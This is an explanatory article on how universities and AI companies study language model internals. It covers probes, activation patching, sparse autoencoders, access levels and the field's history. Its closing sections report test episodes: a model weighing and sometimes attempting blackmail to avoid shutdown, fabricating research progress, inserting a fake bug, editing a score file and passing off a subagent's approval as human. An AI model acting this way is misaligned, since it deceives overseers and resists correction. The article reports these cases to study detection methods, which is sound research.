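# How universities and AI companies share research on the inner workings of large language models

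## What interpretability researchers do and what access they need

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by studying how the model processes information. Much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. University groups, teams inside the companies that build the largest models, non-profits, start-ups and government institutes all do this research, but they work with different models and have different access to the models' internals. Many of their disagreements about how to share the work arise because each research method needs a certain kind of access that ordinary customers of commercial models do not get.

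A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of Pythia-1b, a small model from the non-profit EleutherAI with about a billion weights. The model has sixteen layers, each containing eight attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and a block of 8,192 neurons, which transforms the information at each position separately. For the five words "The keys to the cabinet", the model holds 2,048 numbers per word after each layer, or 10,240 for the whole phrase.

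Developers design a model's training but don't write its weights by hand, so they have to find out afterward what the training produced. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect this gap between what developers design and what they understand to widen as models grow. For example, if a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", the answer is correct and shows that the model didn't simply match the verb to the nearest noun, since "cabinet" would give "is". But the answer doesn't show which calculation produced it. Two models can give identical answers by very different computations, as Barez and colleagues point out, and one of them may rely on a shortcut that fails on the next sentence.

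Explaining the behaviour from the inside means finding the parts of the model that produce it and saying what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into three steps: break the network into simpler components, form a hypothesis about the role of each, then test the hypothesis. For the sentence about the keys, one hypothesis is that something in the model registers that the subject is plural, something brings that information to the place where the verb comes, and something there raises the probability of "are". Research that looks for internal causes of this kind is usually called mechanistic interpretability, although researchers use "mechanistic" in more than one sense.

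### Four methods on one sentence

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, separate methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it. A probe, which only observes, is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from many sentences like the one about the keys, labels each "singular" or "plural", and trains the classifier on some of them. If it then labels the rest correctly much more often than chance, the activations contain the information. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this at the University of Amsterdam with an older kind of network and a thousand training sentences. Their best probe was right 91 per cent of the time on sentences where the network favoured the correct verb, and 65 per cent of the time where it favoured the wrong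 one, against 50 per cent for guessing. The difference is suggestive, but it is only a correlation, and a network may hold information that plays no part in its output. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore also used their probes to alter the activations in mid-sentence, which made the network's verbs considerably more accurate.

Activation patching tests for causes directly. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, here "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", copies some activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the preferred verb changes from "is" to "are". Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, had already traced the effects of individual neurons on agreement in a similar way. Yao and colleagues put numbers on the change. Their "agreement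 gap", G, is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, that of the verb that fits the first sentence and that of the verb that fits the second, averaged over many pairs. In Pythia-1b it is +3.48 when the model processes the first sentence and −3.48 when it processes the second. After they copy in the activations of a chosen set of components, the gap on the first sentence drops to −2.29, and the share of the distance covered is

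sufficiency = (G first − G patched) / (G first − G second) = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 83%.

They also run the opposite test, replacing the activations of the same components with averages over many sentences, which removes whatever was specific to this sentence. The gap shrinks by 78 per cent, from 3.48 to 0.76, and they call this percentage the necessity of the components.

Patching is slow when a model has some 131,000 neurons to try, so researchers often start with gradients, which measure how much the output changes for a very small change in an activation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate the effect of every component at once from two forward runs of the model and one backward run, though the estimate is only a linear approximation. Yao and colleagues use a related estimate to pick candidates and then actually intervene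 on them.

The figures of 83 and 78 per cent are for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. This circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the word "keys" amplify the signal that the subject is plural, the head brings that signal to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there adjust the probabilities of the verbs. Yao and colleagues searched parts of the model that contain roughly six thousand times as many neurons. They do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. A second head carries a weaker signal, they chose some of the neurons by hand, and the circuit fails on sentences with an added adverb. They could also trace how the circuit developed, because Pythia comes with snapshots from its training. The model learned agreement in the first 2 per cent of training. Long after that, the circuit kept shrinking and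 a different attention head replaced its main one, but the answers stayed almost the same, so nobody could have detected these changes from the answers alone.

Single neurons are awkward units, since one neuron is often active for several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

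Here x is the list of activations, each v is a direction that stands for a feature, each f is the strength of that feature (nearly always zero), b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of Pythia-1b, with dictionaries 64 times as long as the lists of activations. They looked for circuits on the same grammatical task, with phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. The error ε was between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Training the autoencoders was the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. Researchers still dispute whether such features are better units than neurons, and the 18-neuron circuit needed no autoencoder.

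### Open, closed and frontier models

The Pythia models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use it only through an interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this with their leading commercial models. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Frontier models can be open-weight or closed, but they have tended to be closed. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) compared models on a standard knowledge test in *NNsight and NDIF*, and the best open-weight model scored lower than the best closed ones.

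Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them read, and usually change, the model's weights and activations. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, include access to gradients and the ability to train the model further. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box auditing to crash-testing a car, and auditing with the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. White-box access to a closed model is normally limited to its owner, whom *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats as the typical white-box investigator.

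"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but papers define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for limited access to internals, including a view of activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for access to logs, system prompts and similar material, without any internals. Only the first kind would let a researcher train a probe. Outside researchers can do white-box work without a copy of the weights, since a developer can run their experiments on its own machines and send back the results. Controlled arrangements like this are called structured access.

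### What each method needs

The table lists the access requirements, with a plain test of behaviour for comparison. It also includes training-data attribution, a family of methods that trace a behaviour back to the texts a model learned it from.

| Method | Outputs | Activations | Power to change activations | Gradients | Training data | Heavy computing beyond running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
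| Test of behaviour | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Probe | Only to compare with behaviour | Yes | No | No | No, but labelled examples | No |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Grows with the number of components |
| Gradient estimate of patching | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Little |
| Circuit discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Some |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only to test the features | Yes | Only to test the features | No | No, but a large body of text | Yes |
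| Training-data attribution | Yes | Usually not | No | Often | Yes | Often |

An ordinary commercial interface returns outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted in 2024 that such interfaces return neither activations nor gradients, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors of frontier systems still often get only this level of access, at the developer's discretion. Researchers who study a closed model as customers therefore cannot use probes, patching, circuit discovery or sparse autoencoders. Training-data attribution fails for the further reason that commercial vendors do not share their training data, according to *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024).

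Customers can still test the model's behaviour, which is valuable. If the interface returns the probabilities of both verbs, a customer can measure the agreement gap on the sentence about the keys as well as the developer can. But the customer cannot measure the gap after patching, and so cannot tell which components caused the gap.

Researchers don't need permission to study a model with open weights, but they do need hardware that can run it. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a well-equipped laboratory could study models of up to 70 billion weights in 2024, but a model of 530 billion needed about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors just to run. Researchers mostly studied small models. Among the papers in their survey that appeared after February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored under 40 per cent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although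 much more capable models were free to download. Habit and convenience may be part of the reason, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering difficulties are a large part too.

### Who does the work

University groups have studied model internals the longest, and they work mainly on open-weight models. The study of the 18-neuron circuit comes from the University of Texas at Austin and ETH Zurich. A group at Northeastern University develops methods and operates the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs other researchers' experiments on large open models. Company teams, such as those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can apply every method in the table to their employer's models, but the employer decides what they may use and publish.

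The remaining institutions include non-profits, start-ups and a government body. EleutherAI, a non-profit, trains open models for research. LawZero, the non-profit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works, took part in the survey by Barez and colleagues. Goodfire and Martian are start-ups with researchers in the field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates frontier models before their release, but Charnock and colleagues report that it had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some researchers work across different types of institution. In the Barez survey, one author lists both MIT and Anthropic as her affiliations, and company researchers wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with academics, non-profit staff and a start-up employee.

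Views differ on whether progress requires access to the internals of frontier models. A model with a billion weights was enough for a detailed account of one rule of English grammar. It is much less certain that small open models can stand in for frontier ones in studies of deception or of plans that unfold over thousands of words. If they cannot, someone has to decide who may study the internals of closed models, and companies have reason to be cautious because activations and gradients make a model easier to copy. When a company publishes a circuit from a model whose internals only its own staff can access, outsiders can read the argument and test the model's answers but cannot repeat the patching, so it is unclear who else could confirm the result.

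## How two research communities came to study the same models

Two groups of researchers with different origins study the internals of language models. Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, began around 2016 with questions about grammar. The second group, which calls its work mechanistic interpretability, grew out of an image recognition project at OpenAI. Many of its members joined because they thought advanced AI might endanger humanity.

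*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the fullest history of both groups. Naomi Saphra worked at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and Sarah Wiegreffe at the non-profit laboratory Ai2 and the University of Washington. Both belong to the academic community, and they cite their own papers among the academic work that came first. They assign authors to a community by background and professional contacts, which is a matter of judgement. But they discussed the paper with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading mechanistic researchers, and readers can check parts of the history against mechanistic researchers' public writing from the time.

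### Questions about grammar

Older NLP systems relied on linguistic features that people had chosen, such as parts of speech. Neural networks could do without them, and some researchers objected to abandoning that linguistic knowledge. Much of the early research on the networks' internals looked for those concepts in the networks, according to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2018 survey by Belinkov and Glass. They found forerunners of this research from before the revival of deep learning, while Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies of linguistic structure to 2016. In one of those studies, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg asked whether a network could learn to match verbs to their subjects. Researchers now trace the same ability through Pythia with the sentence about the keys.

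Linzen and two colleagues from Tilburg University then organised a workshop, BlackboxNLP, at a large NLP conference in Brussels in November 2018. It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people at the conference signed up. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes the work presented. Some researchers varied the input systematically and measured the effect on performance, some tested what they could decode from a network's activations, and some redesigned networks to make them easier to explain. The papers included the Amsterdam study that probed a network for singular and plural subjects.

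Many of these researchers had previously struggled to find an audience. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, gave "Interpretability and Analysis" its own track at its annual conference. Stanford's NLP course that winter also included a lecture on the subject, *Analysis and Interpretability of Neural NLP* (Hewitt, 2020).

By then the academics had found serious faults in their own methods. Without careful experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations. A flexible probe can learn a task from its labelled examples even if the network hasn't learned it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control: train the same probe on arbitrary labels, and distrust it if it learns those too. Other researchers argued over whether a model's attention pattern,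 which shows how much each word draws on the others, explains its output. *Attention is not Explanation* drew a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, which Wiegreffe co-wrote. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that mechanistic researchers later repeated these debates, especially the one about correlation and causation.

### A new name for work on image models

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, on 10 March 2020. Its six authors all worked at OpenAI and mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits recur in different models. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim.

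Olah and colleagues' best example of a circuit was a set of neurons that respond to curved edges. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle and receives signals from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The connection between an early detector and a later one at the same angle is a grid of 25 weights. The positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. To test this explanation, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. They also pointed out that a wrong explanation can be clearly exposed, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

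This was new in computer vision. The usual interpretability method there was the saliency map, which uses gradients to mark the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. Several papers had shown that these maps could mislead. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, Olah explained that he introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague tired of such maps had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", and he wanted such sceptics to take a second look. The word "mechanistic" is easy to miss in *Zoom In*. It appears in a note on author contributions, which dates Olah's first work on the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018.

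The name came out of an argument within computer vision, which in 2020 was still the centre of machine learning. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at one of the main machine learning conferences that year cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference. NLP researchers occasionally borrowed saliency maps but mostly used probes, attention patterns and experiments on neurons, so they had no comparable reason to want a new name.

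Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they published their first report on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering and compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In March 2022 they published a report on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence "ABABA", some attention heads find an earlier A, others attend to the token that came after it, and the model predicts B.

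NLP researchers had already described what individual attention heads do. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the Anthropic report with explaining how pairs of heads work together, and say it excited academics as well. But they argue that the newcomers' work on language, unlike their work on vision, directly continued existing research in both its goals and its methods.

### Why the groups missed each other

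The split between the two communities never exactly matched the split between universities and companies. In 2017, OpenAI researchers reported that a single neuron in a language model tracked sentiment, and Saphra and Wiegreffe treat that paper as part of the earlier NLP tradition. Many mechanistic researchers came from outside NLP or from outside machine learning.

The two groups published in different places. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on the chat services Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. When OpenAI published *Zoom In*, a forum contributor immediately recommended it and summarised its claims. Academics in NLP submitted their papers to peer-reviewed conferences. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, mechanistic researchers may have mistaken academics' absence from the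 forums for a lack of interest, when many academics did not know about the discussions there. The ACL's rules on preprints, since relaxed, added to the separation by discouraging people who were used to circulating work at once.

The Circuits researchers had academic contacts, but in fields other than NLP. Olah and colleagues mention earlier talks at a visualisation workshop, two Canadian AI institutes and a centre for theoretical neuroscience. They invited anyone interested to join the project on Slack, and they thanked neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in their methods. They wrote that their research fitted badly into established venues because interpretability had no agreed objects of study, methods or standards for judging results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies with human users, while the Circuits researchers wanted to make claims about a network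 that an experiment could refute, as a biologist would about an organism. They also sensed some anxiety among interpretability researchers that others found such work too qualitative to be scientific.

Different motives widened the gap. Academics wanted to know what networks learn about language, and many of them still use linguistics and the theory of computation as tools. Many mechanistic researchers wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and some of them doubted that they should publish at all. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) warned that understanding a network better can help people build more powerful ones, and that an author cannot take back a published insight. They knew of two papers on more capable models whose authors confirmed that the work on induction heads had been a core motivation. Apart from these two, they thought that interpreting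 particular networks had led to very few gains in capability. They recommended showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed. One expected that any understanding deep enough to make AI safe would also make it much more powerful, and he wanted organisations to set up confidentiality agreements in advance. Nanda opposed secrecy and wanted a large field with "significant effort from academia", even if that brought in people excited about more capable AI. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one reader supported keeping results within a local circle. Another, who had students at the University of Melbourne, wanted to recruit academics aggressively, arguing that they would publish something anyway and it might as well be interpretability.

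Since prominent researchers favored publishing, fear of advancing AI capabilities probably explains only part of the shortage of papers. Effort and incentives must also have mattered. Hobbhahn and Chan note that academia usually does not count blog posts as research, so a result that had already reached its intended readers on a forum needed considerable extra work before university researchers would notice it. Nanda described rewriting one of his results for a peer-reviewed venue in 2023 as "a bunch of effort", though he hoped it would interest academics in the field.

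### The dispute over rediscovered methods

In 2023 mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, and some NLP researchers complained in public that the newcomers did not know the literature. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a new paper on interpreting and controlling language models but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in another piece were old, apart from its use of an autoencoder, which he suspected was unnecessary for many of the findings. These are short social media posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe chose to support a view they share. They show that some academics were annoyed, but not how often mechanistic researchers repeated old work.

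The history of activation patching gives firmer evidence because the papers have dates. In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Belinkov on how GPT models store facts. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues, including Belinkov, used it to study gender bias in language models, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it at the third BlackboxNLP workshop to study how networks handle entailment and negation. The 2021 study by Finlayson and colleagues, which traced agreement through individual neurons, also predates the paper Nanda credited.

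Nanda's mistake was small, since the paper he named was partly the work of academics who had used the technique before, but it could still mislead a newcomer. Vig and colleagues presented their experiments as causal mediation analysis, an established statistical method for separating direct from indirect effects, so a reader who began in 2022 had less reason to look there. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that popular mechanistic guides often start their reviews of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which would leave out all the work from 2016 to 2020.

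The guide also classified activation patching as mechanistic but the paper by Meng and colleagues as not mechanistic, although they had used patching to edit a model. Nanda gave no strict technical definition of the field. He wrote that it "feels distinct" and referred to its culture and "research taste". Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that no technical boundary was left. They add that gradient methods, which Olah had wanted to get away from, have returned to mechanistic research. This second point is weaker, because researchers who use gradients to estimate the effect of patching can check the estimate by patching, whereas a saliency map of an image offers no such check by itself.

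Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, writing a year later, report the mechanistic side's reply that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models than earlier work had. Induction heads are a fair example, and circuits have since influenced NLP researchers too. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that the mechanistic community made interpretability popular and brought in energy and opportunities, including millions of dollars in grants from effective altruist charities. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka believe the clash ended in a productive dialogue, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for much of this history, so their account is not independent. They differ from Saphra and Wiegreffe in writing that AI safety was the common goal of both communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect the concern about catastrophic risk with the mechanistic side and describe the shared motives as curiosity, social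 responsibility and the wish for better tools.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use the word. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causes inside a model that explain how it gets from input to output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the mechanistic community, whatever its method, and in the broad cultural sense all interpretability research is mechanistic. The same piece of work can therefore qualify or fail depending on the speaker:

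| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching by Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's report on induction heads, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A probe by an NLP researcher, with no intervention | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same probe by someone who entered through AI safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
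| An NLP researcher's test of behaviour | No | No | No | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads would not meet this definition, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern. The 18-neuron circuit for verb agreement would presumably not meet it either.

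The meaning of "mechanistic" interpretability widened in stages. Anthropic's 2021 definition covered only reverse engineering a model's computations. The organisers of a 2024 workshop also compared the work to reverse engineering and added that researchers often examine weights and activations, but they did not specify which methods count. Many recent papers use "mechanistic" for any inspection of a model's internals. After a community had formed under the name, people also began to use the word for the researchers in it. Andreas wrote in 2024 that he still did not fully understand the distinction between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability, which seemed to depend mainly on "the authors' social network".

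Academics had practical reasons to adopt the label "mechanistic interpretability". Students need supervisors, funders need people to fund, and much of the growth in interpretability was on the mechanistic side. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people who had not yet started a doctorate which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. The mechanistic researchers did not object to newcomers using the term. Nanda was happy that people outside effective altruism were using it, and Olah remarked that it had become an umbrella term. But Saphra and Wiegreffe worry that a common name can make the field look united while its two halves continue to duplicate each other's research.

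Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that academia has not broadly adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". In Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, they found 23 items from 2024 for the term together with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that such searches miss forum posts and papers that use the methods without the name. Their count also covers every discipline that uses machine learning, so the term could be common among the language model specialists Saphra and Wiegreffe describe and still make up a small share of the total.

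Even with a common name, the two groups mostly met separately. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that their new interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to the specialised NLP venues. In slides from November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe still noted that members of the mechanistic community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP despite invitations, although new workshops that year had speakers from both sides. Joint work has since become easier to find. Nanda worked with Geiger, whose 2020 use of patching his guide had overlooked, on the list of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, appears in the ACL's 2026 proceedings.

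## The case for doing interpretability inside the companies that train the models

Anthropic made interpretability a central part of its plans when its founders left OpenAI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why he thinks the subject is so important. He asks universities and competitors to join in, but his essay also contains most of the argument for doing much of the work inside the companies that train the models.

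Amodei worries that a model could learn to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Developers can check for this by talking to the model, but he compares that to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He would rather give the model a "brain scan", much as a doctor takes an MRI before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working. Chris Olah, another co-founder of Anthropic, often says that developers grow these systems more than they build them, so the scan has to find structures that nobody planned.

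Amodei also thinks there is little time to develop interpretability. In 2025 he was ready to bet strongly that it would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

There are four arguments for doing this work at the developer. The most capable models exist inside a company before anyone else can use them, so their worst behaviour is likely to appear there first. Studying them takes engineers, computing power and copies of the model from different stages of training, all of which the developer already has. The developer can also act on a finding by changing the training or holding back the release. Finally, the weights have to stay secure. Amodei touches on this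 only in a footnote, where he notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier model developer now has a team that tries to find out what its own AI is doing. Anthropic's team describes its work as "a foundation for AI safety and positive outcomes". Google DeepMind describes its tools as a microscope and looks for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Two Anthropic studies show how much progress a company team has made towards such aims on its own models.

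### Tracing the steps to an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They built a "replacement model" in which features stand in for the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the construction. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron blocks in that layer and all later ones. Training adjusts the features to minimise

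loss = Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a)

Here y is the output of a neuron block in the original model and ŷ is the features' reconstruction of it, so the first term penalises reconstruction errors. In the second term, a is the strength of a feature, ‖w‖ is the size of its output weights, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. This term penalises active features, which limits the number active on any one token to around a hundred. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

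The replacement model is far from exact. On a small research model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next token as the original for half of a set of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80 per cent confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back what each reconstruction missed and copy the original model's attention patterns. These corrections force the output to match exactly, but the replacement may still reach it by a different route.

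They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the answer on that one prompt. To calculate one feature's influence on another, they multiply the first feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. With the usual settings, removing the least important parts leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.

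Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced other state capitals, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it produced "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

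Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

These are selected successes. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on it for safety audits. They think the method would very likely miss the computation that mattered, so a search that finds nothing is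 very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Reading words the model has not said

Anthropic's second study looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose h is the list of activations at one word in a middle layer, and h_final is the corresponding list in the last layer, at the same word or a later one. They measure how a tiny change in h would change h_final, and average the result over a thousand texts:

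J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the activations by J estimates their typical effect on the last layer. The model's output step then converts this estimate into a score for every token, which gives a ranked list of words. Because J is averaged over many texts, the list reflects what the activations generally dispose the model to say. A calculation on one text would also reflect how the model happens to use them there.

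For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact. The swap produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

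The patterns that the lens detects make up at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they have a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens captures, about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and everything else. Swapping the part the lens captures for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent.

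Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on these patterns. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This limits the lens's usefulness for safety because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it might not reveal bad behaviour that training had made automatic.

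The researchers also used it on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" ranked highly, as did "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words connected with tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It still declined on ethical grounds in the great majority of runs, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

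Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, is more cautious about this result. Anthropic invited him to comment, and in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he points out that removing those directions may only stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and that what it writes affects what it does next, though he still expects some real effect.

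### What internal analysis contributed before a release

Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 discusses an episode in which an automated auditor invited the model to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored these results and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up.

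Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the invented results and found "fake", "injection" and "fraud" near the top of the list. They conclude that the model left the results out because it had recognised them as a prompt injection, a text planted to manipulate it. From the answer alone, the omission would look like a cover-up. Nanda was impressed by the prompt-injection explanation because he would not have thought of it himself, but it doesn't account for the invented progress.

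Gurnee and colleagues also examined four episodes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a false one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" ranked highly in the lens as the model typed the false numbers. In a third, the model did not disclose a correction, and in the fourth, it passed off its own subagent's approval as a human's.

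The fairly narrow claim about these cases is that the lens shows signs of deceptive intent where the nearby text doesn't. Someone who read the whole record could have seen the altered score file without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues present the episodes as examples of what the lens can show, and they do not say that the readings delayed the release or changed the model. They recommend the lens as one tool among several and say explicitly that they do not claim it is enough for monitoring.

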